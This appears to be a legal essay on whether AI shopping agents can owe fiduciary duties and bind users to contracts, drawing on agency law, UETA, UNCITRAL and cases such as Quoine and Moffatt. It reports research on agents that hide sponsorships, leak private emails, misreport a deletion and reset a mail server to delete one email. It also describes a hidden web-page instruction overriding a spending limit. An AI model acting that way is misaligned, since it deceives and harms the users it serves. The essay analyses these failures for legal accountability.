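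Kolt uses these duties to identify what can go wrong with AI agents, but doesn't argue that AI agents already owe them. In one of his examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which website to use, what to sell and how to find customers. A human agent would have to interpret it reasonably, based on what the principal probably wants, and would sometimes have to ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be unsure about their users' goals so that they are more likely to ask. However, answering each question takes some of the time the user hoped to save.

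The duty to inform is harder to apply to an AI agent. It covers facts that the agent knows or should know, and researchers cannot yet reliably determine what a language model knows or whether it reports this accurately.

Kolt also doubts that the usual ways of enforcing an agent's duties would work on AI. A share of the profits can make a human agent try harder, but money doesn't necessarily motivate an AI agent. The philosopher Matthew Oliver has pointed out that if developers designed one to seek money, they might create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Fines and prison don't deter software either, and many failures come from a lack of competence, which better incentives wouldn't fix. People can monitor an AI agent, but not easily when it works much faster than they do, and a second AI agent that monitors the first may have the same faults.

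However, Lawrence Solum pointed out decades ago that corporations raise a similar difficulty, and the law regulates them anyway. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue that the companies that produce AI systems may care a great deal about their reputations. Kolt cites both. If penalties can influence the provider, the provider is the natural party to bear the duties.

### Are AI agents ready to be fiduciaries?

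In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues examine the duties one at a time and argue that today's AI agents cannot fulfill any of them.

**Loyalty.** Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how 23 language models handle conflicts of interest when recommending products. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Some promoted payday loans when the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, told them to. Outsiders can also take advantage of an agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira and colleagues, describes agents that handed over 124 emails containing Social Security numbers and medical records after someone other than the owner made the request sound urgent.

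**Disclosure.** One of Shapira's agents told a researcher that it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from a memory file, but they were still in the text of the current session. Agents are also bad at estimating how much computing their work will use. Bai and colleagues found that the same model could use 30 times as much computing on one run of a coding task as on another, and that models underestimated their own use.

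**Care.** Another agent reset an entire mail server to delete one email. Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 leading agents and found that reliability had improved less than accuracy over 18 months. Courts also have no established standard for judging AI agents. A court can compare a broker with other competent brokers, using licensing rules and earlier malpractice cases, but it can't determine from a benchmark score what a careful AI agent would have done.

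AI agents overlook some of their users' instructions, particularly in long or complicated tasks, and sometimes follow instructions they should refuse. They also have trouble telling who is instructing them. In one of Shapira's cases, an outsider got administrator access by copying the owner's display name.

These results come from models available by early 2026, and Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that they may change within a year. Newer agents probably make fewer such mistakes. The findings on sponsored products may last longer, because a more capable model could be better at following a company's instructions to favor its sponsors.

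The evidence also doesn't establish the conclusion, because failing to perform a duty isn't the same as being unable to owe one. A careless human broker still owes a duty of care, and the client can sue because the broker failed to meet it. The evidence gives Maya good reason not to trust an AI agent as she would trust a good human fiduciary. But software cannot owe her duties for other reasons, mainly that it isn't a legal person and has nothing to lose. If the provider owes the duties, a reset mail server is evidence that the provider has breached them.

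### Who owes the duties instead?

Whether an AI agent can hold powers or owe duties depends partly on whose agent it is. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission, describes several arrangements. In one, a customer asks an airline's own AI agent to book a flight. The customer is a third party, however helpful the agent is, because the agent acts for the airline. In another, a new author hires LitAI, an imaginary literary agency whose software sends manuscripts to publishers, and LitAI is the author's legal agent.

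LitAI's software couldn't be a subagent, meaning an agent whom another agent appoints to help. A subagent must be personally liable to the author and must put the author's interests ahead of LitAI's. The software meets neither requirement, because it has no assets and its developers' instructions override the author's. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that the only plausible arrangement is for LitAI to be the agent and take full responsibility for what its software does.

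Maya's case falls between these two. Her agent's provider doesn't act for the airline, but it may never have agreed to represent her either. She can tell the agent which flight to buy, but she has no power to change the instructions the provider has given it.

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law isn't equipped to deal with the companies that design, build and market AI agents. Lee calls these companies "shadow principals". They exert a "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" on what an agent does, even while it supposedly acts for the user. Lee wants to adapt agency law to deal with them rather than abandon it.

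Desai and Riedl give an example of this influence. In February 2025, OpenAI published a specification for its models with a "chain of command", under which the platform's instructions take priority over developers', and developers' over users'. In one approved response, a shop's assistant declines to help a customer with a competitor's product and offers to talk about the shop's own products instead. An AI agent that did this would in effect be the shop's agent and not the customer's.

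The problem is harder to notice when the user gets roughly what they asked for. Desai and Riedl imagine a user who tells an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent buys one for $350 because the agent's provider earns a commission from the seller, although another seller has the identical model for $300. The agent has stayed within the spending limit, and the user may be pleased with the purchase. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

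Hohfeld's terms help show what is strange about a shadow principal. An ordinary principal controls the agent and is also exposed to the agent's power. A provider has much of the control but normally none of the exposure, since the airline has no claim against the provider for the fare. Unless some other rule makes the provider answerable to Maya, it can influence what she buys without being bound by the result.

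Employers' liability might supply such a rule. Employers must pay for wrongs that their employees commit within the scope of their jobs, and some scholars would make providers pay for their AI agents in the same way. Cheong and colleagues think the rule fits AI agents badly, because courts decide what falls within a job by considering factors such as personal motives and drunkenness, which software doesn't have. But if an AI agent never acts for purposes of its own, it may be easier to treat everything it does for a user as part of the job. Their other worry, which is harder to answer, is that the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it and the developer that built the agent may all have contributed to a bad purchase, and an outsider can seldom tell which of them caused it.

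### What the provider's duty would have to contain

Suppose a legislature gave Maya claims against the provider like those she would have against Ben. It would need to rewrite some of Ben's duties for a company that runs software for millions of people. The table adapts the duties, drawing partly on proposals by Kolt, Desai and Riedl, and Cheong and colleagues.

| Duty | What the provider would owe Maya | Example of a breach |
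|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | It doesn't steer her purchases for its own gain or a seller's, or use her information for other purposes, unless she has agreed | The agent picks a $380 flight over an equally good one at $340 because the first airline pays a commission |
| Disclosure | It tells her when its own rules or interests have overridden her instructions, and explains a purchase that she cannot undo before the agent makes it | The agent leaves out an airline that has no deal with the provider, and she never finds out |
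| Care | It tests the agent for the tasks it advertises, and has the agent ask when an instruction is unclear in a way that matters | The agent books a nonrefundable flight to the wrong Portland |
| Obedience | It makes the agent keep to her lawful limits, and check that new instructions really come from her | A hidden message on a web page persuades the agent to ignore the $400 limit |

The duty of loyalty would need an exception. If the provider always had to put Maya's wishes first, it would have to build the henchman that O'Keefe and colleagues warn about. Even human agents have to follow only lawful instructions. The provider should therefore be free to stop Maya from using the agent to commit fraud. It shouldn't be able to use the same exception to protect its commissions, so it would have to tell her which kind of rule had overridden her instructions.

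Maya would also need a way to prove a breach. She sees only the ticket, while the provider has the system prompt and the records of what the agent did. Cheong and colleagues propose logging which company shaped the agent's behavior at each stage and every case in which a provider's rules or incentives override the user's goals. Kolt, adapting an idea from privacy law, suggests presuming the agent disloyal unless it can justify its actions as serving the user's interests. If the provider had to supply that justification, missing records would weaken the provider's case rather than Maya's.

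Cheong and colleagues propose, more modestly, that companies tell users that an AI agent isn't a fiduciary and owes no duty of loyalty, much as financial advisers already disclose whether they are fiduciaries or brokers. Companies could do this immediately, and it would correct a false impression that the word "agent" encourages. But disclosure would only make Maya aware that she has no claim.

Even if the law did give Maya a claim, she might lose it. Contracts can modify an agent's duties, and according to *Agents Aren’t Agents*, providers often use their terms of service to cap what they have to pay, require private arbitration and rule out class actions. If the provider can remove its duty of loyalty by editing its terms, Maya has a claim but also a liability, in Hohfeld's sense, to lose it. To keep the claim, she would also need an immunity. A statute could provide one by making the core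 of the duty impossible to waive. It might still let her agree to a particular commission after the provider had told her about it, as she could with Ben.

Finally, Kolt raises the possibility that one provider's AI agents will negotiate for both the buyer and the seller. If the airline's sales agent came from Maya's provider, the provider would owe loyalty to two parties who want different prices. A human agent in this position could ask both principals for consent, but Kolt thinks getting specific, informed consent from millions of users would be impractical, if not impossible. A legislature could instead require the provider to keep the two agents separate, so that the airline's agent never receives the information that Maya would have paid $400.

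## When an AI agent's act binds its principal to a contract

As in Hohfeld's example of the mailed offer, an offer gives the other side a power to accept, and acceptance gives both sides claims and duties. Before acceptance, the person who made the offer can usually withdraw it, so each side can still change the other's legal position. If a buyer replies to a seller's offer with a different price, the reply is normally a new offer, which the seller has the power to accept.

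Suppose an airline's website offers Maya a seat for $620. Her AI agent clicks "Buy", although she told it to spend at most $400. Maya has the power to accept the offer, so the dispute is about whether the agent's click counts as her acceptance. A human agent's click could count through actual authority, through apparent authority, or because Maya ratified the purchase afterwards. It is doubtful whether software can be a legal agent, but the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects US courts to use these doctrines anyway, by asking whether the person or company that deployed the software authorized what it did.

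### Actual authority

Under section 2.01 in the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done, and this belief accords with what the principal has communicated to the agent. Ben has no actual authority to buy the $620 ticket, even if he is sure Maya would love the flight, because she told him to spend no more than $400.

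Many cases are less clear. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) prints and illustrates, extends actual authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, and Ben may pay a $9 booking fee on a $380 fare. If the fare is $400 and taxes and baggage add $220, his authority depends on how a reasonable person in his position would read "at most $400", and most people would probably read it as the total. If Maya had said "around $400" and mentioned she had to get to her sister's wedding, a $430 ticket might be within his authority. He could then arguably pay even $620 for the last seat on the last flight, though he would be wise to call her first.

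Authority to buy something doesn't include authority to accept every term that comes with it. In one of Open Casebook's examples, Paul asks Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. The seller, who bullied Paul in junior high, adds a clause that sends any claim about the bullying to private arbitration. Adam has no authority to agree to that clause. Similarly, in *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), a court held that a tax and estate planning attorney who signed an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital's admission form had no authority to do so.

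AI agents will face this problem constantly, because they click through terms of service that their users never see. *Contracting by Agent*, from the law firm FBT Gibbons, separates the question of whether the agent could make the purchase from the question of whether the purchase amounted to assent to a particular set of terms. Maya's agent can presumably accept the airline's ordinary baggage rules for her, since nobody can fly without them. A preticked box that enrolls her in a $99-a-year travel club is more like the bullying clause.

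### What software can "reasonably believe"

Under section 2.01, actual authority depends on what the agent believes, and it is unclear what it could mean for a language model to believe something. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* presents it as an advantage of agency law that nobody has to decide whether an AI has intentions of its own. That seems right for apparent authority, which depends on what the seller believes, but it is harder to say of actual authority.

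A court could look for a belief inside the model, but researchers cannot yet do this reliably. It could instead treat the provider as the legal agent and ask what the provider believed. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, think that a provider that operates a shopping agent may well be the customer's legal agent, depending on how the customer set up the software and what terms they accepted. But nobody at the provider has thought about Maya's flight, and the company has beliefs only about how its software behaves in general.

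The simplest solution is to drop the belief requirement and ask what a reasonable person with the same instructions would have understood. Section 2.02 already comes close to this. If the agent doesn't know what the principal meant, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would interpret the instructions in context. On this reading, the $620 purchase lacks actual authority whatever went on inside the model. The same is true if a hidden message on a web page told the agent that Maya had raised her limit to $700. The message didn't come from Maya, so a belief based on it doesn't accord with anything she communicated.

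The "agent's position" would still need some adjusting. Section 2.02 counts circumstances of which the agent has notice, and an AI agent may have access to ten years of Maya's email. If she once wrote to a friend that she would pay anything to be at that wedding, a human assistant would probably never have seen it. If a court counted everything the software could have searched, the authority she gave the agent would depend on messages she had forgotten and never meant as instructions. It would be safer to count only what she told the agent and what it retrieved for the task, which its logs may show.

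Implied authority can also grow over time. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests it might arise when a user repeatedly lets an AI agent perform a type of task without intervening. If Maya has paid for three tickets above her stated limits without complaint, a reasonable person might conclude that her limits are only rough guides.

### Apparent authority

Section 2.03 defines apparent authority as a power to affect the principal's legal relations with a third party. An agent has this power when the third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. The agent can have it even when breaking the principal's instructions. The law protects the airline here because Maya chose the agent and knew the limit, while the airline could see neither her instructions nor any sign that something was wrong.

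The airline's knowledge therefore matters a great deal. The table applies the test to the $620 ticket, treating the AI agent as if it were Ben.

| What the airline knew | Does Maya owe the $620? |
|---|---|
| Maya had linked the agent to her airline account, and had paid for five earlier tickets that it ordered. The airline knew of no limit. | Probably. The airline's belief is reasonable and comes from her own conduct. |
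| The order arrived with a record, signed by Maya, that set a limit of $400. | No. The airline couldn't reasonably believe that she had agreed to more. |
| The airline had never dealt with Maya. The agent wrote that its user allowed it to spend up to $700. | Not on this basis. The airline's belief comes from the agent and not from Maya. |
| The agent's messages showed that it had mistaken the $620 fare for 620 Mexican pesos. | Probably not. The airline had good reason to doubt that she wanted the ticket. |
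| The agent used Maya's login, and the airline thought that she was clicking the buttons herself. | Unclear. The airline didn't believe anything about an agent's authority. |

Stern and Greenwood illustrate apparent authority with a bar manager who tells a distributor that she is authorized to buy new products. The distributor can rely on the bar having made her its manager, because managers usually have that authority. Her statement alone wouldn't be enough under section 2.03. AI agents don't yet have an equivalent job title. If Maya links an agent to her airline account, the airline can infer that she wants the agent to do something there, but sellers have little custom or experience from which to infer how much the agent may spend.

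When the airline thinks it is dealing with Maya in person, two other sections of the Restatement may help it. Under section 2.05, people who carelessly cause others to believe that a transaction is on their account can be liable to someone who justifiably relies on that belief to their detriment. If the airline turned away another buyer for the seat, and Maya was careless in giving the software her password, the airline could argue that this section covers her. Under section 2.06, an undisclosed principal, one the seller doesn't know exists, cannot rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than a seller would reasonably have assumed. Maya's situation is the reverse, since the airline knows about her and not about the agent, but the reason for the rule applies equally well because the seller could not have discovered the limit in either case.

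Sellers may soon be able to learn the limits of an AI agent's authority to buy, through protocols described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. A seller who receives a $400 limit can no longer claim ignorance of it, so some sellers might prefer not to ask. But a seller who does ask gets good evidence of actual authority for every order within the limit. That evidence will have gaps, because, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI*, current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorization, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

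### If Maya keeps the ticket

Suppose the airline did receive the $400 limit, so the $620 order didn't bind Maya. She can still ratify the purchase. Under section 4.01 of the Restatement, ratification gives an unauthorized act the effect it would have had if the agent had had actual authority from the start. Maya can ratify by telling the airline that she accepts the ticket, or by acting in a way that justifies the airline in assuming that she does. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, ratification typically occurs when a principal knowingly accepts the benefits of the unauthorized act.

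In Hohfeld's terms, Maya has a power to create the contract and the airline has a liability. The airline can end that liability by withdrawing before she ratifies. What she does next has different effects:

- **She reads the confirmation and takes the flight.** She has ratified the purchase and owes $620.
- **She reads it and cancels within the hour.** She hasn't ratified anything.
- **She reads it, does nothing for three weeks, and then objects when the price falls.** The airline has a good argument that her silence showed consent, particularly if it was holding the seat for her.
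- **The agent reports only "flight booked", and she boards without knowing the price.** She normally hasn't ratified, because she must know the material facts. She may still owe something for the journey.
- **She offers to keep the seat for $400.** This doesn't work as a ratification, since she has to accept the whole transaction or none of it. It is a new offer, which the airline may refuse.

If Maya already owed the fare because of apparent authority, the airline wouldn't need her to ratify, and ratification would matter mainly between her and Ben. It usually ends her claim that he exceeded his instructions, though not if she ratified only to avoid a loss. With an AI agent, ratification could similarly weaken any claim she has against the provider. Someone who receives 50 automated receipts a week may give up claims by not reading them, and courts will have to decide how quickly they expect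 a user to notice an unauthorized purchase.

### The warranty of authority

If Ben has no power to bind Maya, the airline may have a claim against him instead. Under section 6.10 of the Restatement, someone who purports to make a contract for another person impliedly warrants having the power to do so. Without that power, Ben must compensate the airline for its loss, including the benefit it expected from the contract. If Maya refuses the $620 ticket and the airline can resell the seat for only $500, Ben owes $120. He owes nothing if Maya ratifies, if he told the airline that he gave no such warranty, or if the airline knew that he had no actual authority.

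When apparent authority exists, Ben has the power to bind Maya, so he hasn't broken the warranty. If the airline has read the $400 limit, it knows he lacks actual authority and cannot claim under the warranty. The warranty therefore matters mostly in cases like the third row of the table, where the seller honestly relied on the agent's own statement and nothing from the principal supported it.

An AI agent can make the same statement, but it cannot owe the airline $120. Unless the law makes somebody liable in Ben's place, the airline bears the loss. That somebody could be the provider. If the provider is Maya's legal agent, as Stern and Greenwood think possible, it has purported to contract for her and gives the warranty itself. US courts have shown some willingness to treat the company behind the software as an agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California federal court let discrimination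 claims proceed on the theory that Workday, whose AI tools screened job applicants, was an agent of the employers who used them, though the case didn't involve a contract made by software.

A provider could try to disclaim liability in its terms of service with Maya, but those terms don't bind the airline. To use the exception in section 6.10, the provider would have to notify the airline directly, for example in a message sent with every order. Sellers would then at least know about the risk before they sold anything, and might refuse such orders or ask for better proof of authority. Stern and Greenwood also see a business opportunity for third parties that agree to act as the customer's legal agent, much as a "merchant of record" in the payments industry takes on some of the liability for someone else's products.

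### Laws written for automated contracting

Legislators began dealing with automated contracts long before language models existed, mostly without using agency law. The main US text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has enacted. It calls a program that acts without a person's review an "electronic agent" but treats it as a tool. Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms* gives Ohio's version of Section 14, under which the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one. The airline therefore can't refuse to honor a $380 ticket merely because no human on either side looked at the order.

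UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, as the law firm Proskauer notes. Under section 14, the lack of a human doesn't prevent a contract, but other law determines the contract's terms. An order placed by an electronic agent doesn't necessarily bind the person who uses it, and section 14 has no rule about a user's private spending limit.

Section 10 deals with errors and at first looks more promising for Maya. *Section 28-4909*, as published by Justia, lets an individual avoid the effect of an error they made "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The text published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes also requires the individual to tell the other side promptly, to take reasonable steps to return what arrived, and not to have used or benefited from it. The parties can't contract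 out of this protection.

The rule applies to someone who types "11" instead of "1" on a ticket website that has no confirmation page. It doesn't apply to the $620 ticket, because Maya's agent, not Maya, made the error in dealing with the airline's software. Even if a court treated the error as Maya's, most checkout pages let the buyer correct mistakes by displaying the total and asking for confirmation. The agent had that opportunity and still confirmed the purchase. Section 10 then leaves the matter to other law, including the law of mistake.

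The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which covers transactions in interstate or foreign commerce, prevents anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Maya and the airline disagree about whether that condition is met, and the Act has no test for deciding it. E-SIGN matters most where UETA doesn't apply. New York, for example, has its own electronic signatures statute instead of UETA, and Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* quotes a state appellate court that treated E-SIGN's requirement as part of New York law.

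The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024, goes further. It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to whatever procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose" (UNCITRAL, 2025). The accompanying guide says this is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its parameters and who benefited. Maya set the task and would get the flight, so the order would most likely be attributed to her, even though the provider controls much of how the agent works.

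An unexpected outcome alone doesn't prevent attribution under article 7. The article doesn't determine the legal consequences of attribution, and the guide states that it leaves agency law in place. If Ben uses an AI agent to book Maya's flight, the order may count as Ben's act, and agency law then determines whether he has bound Maya.

Article 8, which countries can choose whether to include, prevents the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. In Hohfeld's terms, this gives the user an immunity. Maya probably couldn't use it for the $620 ticket, because plenty of people pay $620 for a flight and the airline had no reason to think she didn't expect the purchase. She would have a better chance with a $6,200 ticket on a route that normally costs $400.

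The first condition in article 8 may become harder to meet as people learn more about AI agents. If everyone knows that agents sometimes ignore spending limits, a seller can argue that Maya should have expected hers to do so. But under the guide, an action is unexpected if the user, had they known of it, wouldn't have made the contract or would have insisted on fundamentally different terms. That helps Maya, though a court would still have to decide what she could *reasonably* have expected.

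Both articles allow the parties to make their own arrangements, and businesses that trade with each other regularly probably should. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides standard terms for this purpose, though the European Law Institute had not adopted them as of the May 2026 draft. Such terms are less useful to Maya, who cannot negotiate the airline's terms.

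UNCITRAL's working group also considered a rule for deciding what a party intended or knew when a machine acted for it. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which somebody put it into operation. The group left the question to judges, and a Singapore court had already faced it.

### Quoine v B2C2

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, involved two programs, neither of them a language model. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, placing around 98% of the orders that kept trading going. B2C2 traded there with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written. The software set its prices from the other orders on the exchange. Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few orders. One ether was then worth about 0.04 bitcoin.

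On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its market-making program, which stopped placing new orders. Six days later, few orders were left on its exchange. Quoine's system wrongly classified two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was now B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

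Quoine had the technical ability to reverse the trades, but it also needed a legal ground because filled orders were irreversible under its own terms. It mainly argued that the contracts were void or voidable because the two customers were mistaken about the price, and B2C2 knew or should have known this.

All the judges accepted that the programs could make contracts. The majority compared the trades to an earlier English case in which insurers were bound by policies that software had issued automatically without their knowledge. B2C2 and the two customers had likewise chosen a way of trading in which nobody would see the terms in advance.

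The majority assessed B2C2's knowledge by looking at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time of programming until the contract was made. It did so because nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, and a program of this kind always gives the same output for the same input. It asked whether Boonen wrote the software when he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Quoine lost on breach of contract, but B2C2's separate claim that Quoine held the bitcoin in trust for it failed.

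The majority also thought that the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange wouldn't break down. Nobody was mistaken about the terms, because both programs had worked as designed, and a mistaken assumption about the circumstances of a contract doesn't make the contract void at common law. The court left open whether the more flexible rules of equity, which can let a party cancel a contract, might cover such a mistake.

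One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought the majority's approach made relief almost impossible, because Boonen would have had to foresee the breakdown or believe that every trade at his fallback price must be an error. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning the actual circumstances. The answer was clear, because Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, since B2C2 still had the bitcoin and no third party had acquired any rights.

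Mance's test seems better for cases this extreme. The majority rejected it mainly because the parties had agreed to trade without a last look at the terms. But people who agree to let software choose a price within a normal market haven't obviously agreed to pay 250 times the market price when the exchange breaks. The majority's rule does offer more certainty, which matters when the buyer's software may resell within milliseconds.

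Maya couldn't cancel her $620 ticket under either test. The airline's programmers had no reason to think that only a mistaken buyer would pay $620, and a reasonable person looking at the order wouldn't have seen an obvious error. The results could differ if an airline listed an economy seat at $6,200 as a placeholder, expecting nobody to buy it, and Maya's agent bought it. She would struggle to cancel under the majority's approach, because her mistake was about how her agent would behave and the airline wasn't trying to exploit anyone. Mance would probably let her cancel if the airline could still resell the seat. If the airline had chosen the price because careless AI agents sometimes paid it, the majority's knowledge test would be met too, but she would still need equity to cover mistakes that aren't about the contract's terms.

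The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which most AI agents are not. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers the non-deterministic case for systems that run without human involvement. A developer who trains a language model doesn't write a rule that produces a particular purchase, so the developer's state of mind is much less informative about that purchase than Boonen's was about the fallback price. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

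Mance also raised a point about agency that nobody had argued. Quoine's system had placed the orders for the two customers, and most of the bitcoin it spent for one of them wasn't in that customer's account. He doubted whether Quoine could have had even apparent authority to sell assets the customer didn't own. If Quoine had no such authority, B2C2 might have had no contract with that customer, regardless of what Boonen knew.

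### Moffatt v Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, involved a seller's chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for about C$1,630 in total and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the application.

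The British Columbia tribunal decided Moffatt v. Air Canada on the basis of negligent misrepresentation, which is a tort rather than a breach of contract, although people often cite the case as one in which a chatbot bound a company to its promise. Moffatt had to prove, and the tribunal found, that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was inaccurate and negligently made, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Air Canada also tried to rely on the terms of its tariff but never produced them.

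Moffatt received C$650.88, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare, plus interest and fees. A contract claim might have produced the same sum, but it would have required that the chatbot's answer changed what Air Canada owed under the ticket, which in Hohfeld's terms is a question about power. The negligence claim requires instead that Air Canada broke a duty to be careful and that the customer relied on the answer. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could therefore defend itself against the negligence claim but not the contract claim. A customer who bought the ticket before asking the chatbot would also lose the negligence claim, because they did not rely on its answer.

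The same reasoning might partly fill the gap left by the warranty of authority. If Maya's agent tells the airline that it may spend $700, the airline could argue that she or the provider negligently let the software make a false statement. Its case would be harder than Moffatt's, because the tribunal based the duty of care on the relationship between a business and its customer. A consumer may not owe an airline the same duty, so a claim against the provider looks stronger. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, a California statute in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, so neither Maya nor the provider could use that defense there.

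No court seems to have decided yet whether a purchase by a language-model agent binds a user whose instructions it ignored. *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, and *Quoine* was about software that followed fixed trading rules. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit gave the most prominent later ruling in August 2026, in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, but that ruling concerned access to customers' accounts under computer-crime statutes. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) warns against reading it as protection from other claims, including contract claims, and Ballard Spahr (2026) tell retailers that they can still try to enforce their terms of service.

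## Which powers can be delegated and passed on

When Maya tells Ben to buy her a flight, she uses her power to authorize him, which is separate from her own power to make a contract with the airline. Most adults have both powers for nearly everything they buy. An American voter, however, has the power to cast a ballot for president but no power to let a friend cast it instead. An act is non-delegable when the principal has what Hohfeld calls a disability, meaning that nothing the principal says can give anyone else the power to do it. A corporation, by contrast, can use its powers only by giving them to people, because it can't sign or click anything itself.

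People cannot confer more power than they hold. Under section 3.04 of the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an individual can be a principal only if, when the agent acts, the individual would have the capacity to do the same thing in person. Mrs. Mitchell couldn't legally guarantee her husband's debt, so she couldn't do it through him either. The agent's own capacity matters much less. Section 3.05 ordinarily lets any person receive power to affect someone else's legal relations, so a 16-year-old agent can bind an adult to a contract that the teenager could have backed out of as the buyer. Section 3.05 covers only persons, but the reasoning carries over to software quite well, since what Maya can authorize depends on her capacity, not her agent's.

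People also cannot delegate an act that the law requires them to do themselves. Under section 3.04(3), an agent's performance of such an act doesn't count as theirs. Suppose Maya's professional association requires members to vote personally in its online election, and she gives her AI agent her login and tells it whom to choose. The agent has her permission and the technical ability to vote, but no power to cast her vote. The Restatement doesn't list the acts that can't be delegated. Other areas of law determine which acts these are, each for its own reasons.

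### Acts people must do themselves

In most US states, a person who can't hold a pen may have someone else sign their will in their presence and at their direction. But nobody else may decide to make the will, and even a broad power of attorney generally doesn't authorize an agent to make one. A will takes effect only after the death of the one person who could say that the agent got it wrong, and the agent may be one of the people who benefit. An AI agent can therefore draft Maya's will but can't make it for her. Her will can, however, give her sister a power to choose which of the children gets the house, as long as Maya herself decides to delegate that choice.

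The rules on delegating votes are less uniform. American voters can't appoint a proxy in public elections, while British voters can in some circumstances. Shareholders often appoint proxies, and section 3.12 of the Restatement allows some that the shareholder can't revoke. A shareholder may sell the shares and the votes with them, so there is less reason to stop someone else from casting those votes. Political votes aren't supposed to be for sale, and they would be easier to sell if voters could hand them over. Britain accepts some of that risk so that people who are away can vote.

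Most places require both people to be present at their wedding so that an official can see that they consent. Montana lets an active-duty member of the armed forces marry through a stand-in, even if the other spouse is absent too. The stand-in only says the words. A person cannot authorize a stand-in, or an AI agent, to choose a spouse and enter the marriage on that person's behalf.

An oath is personal because it ties a statement to someone who knows the facts and can go to prison for lying about them. A lawyer can't swear on a client's behalf that the client saw a car run a red light. An AI agent can't be imprisoned, so its oath would be worth very little. A similar problem comes up when the airline's check-in page asks Maya to declare that she has packed no spare lithium batteries. Her agent can tick the box, but it hasn't seen the suitcase, so it should ask her first.

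The law usually allows someone else to do the physical part of these acts. It mostly requires the person responsible to make the decision themselves, or to have the knowledge behind a statement, and people may be most tempted to leave those parts to an AI agent.

### Prescriptions and the Utah pilot

Maya can't authorize Ben to prescribe her an acne cream, because she has no power to prescribe it. Her doctor has that power but can't pass it to an unlicensed friend, because the state gives it only to people who have passed its tests and whom it can discipline. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, told Utah's regulators that no software holds a medical license or takes on a physician's professional duties. An AI agent can prescribe only if the state changes the rules.

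Utah did so for one company in October 2026. Nolla Health's app can issue first-time prescriptions for acne treatments to adults in the state, without an office visit. It can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it doesn't cover severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of the one-year pilot:

- For the first 100 patients, a licensed physician reviews and approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
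- In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
- After that, physicians review a sample every week.

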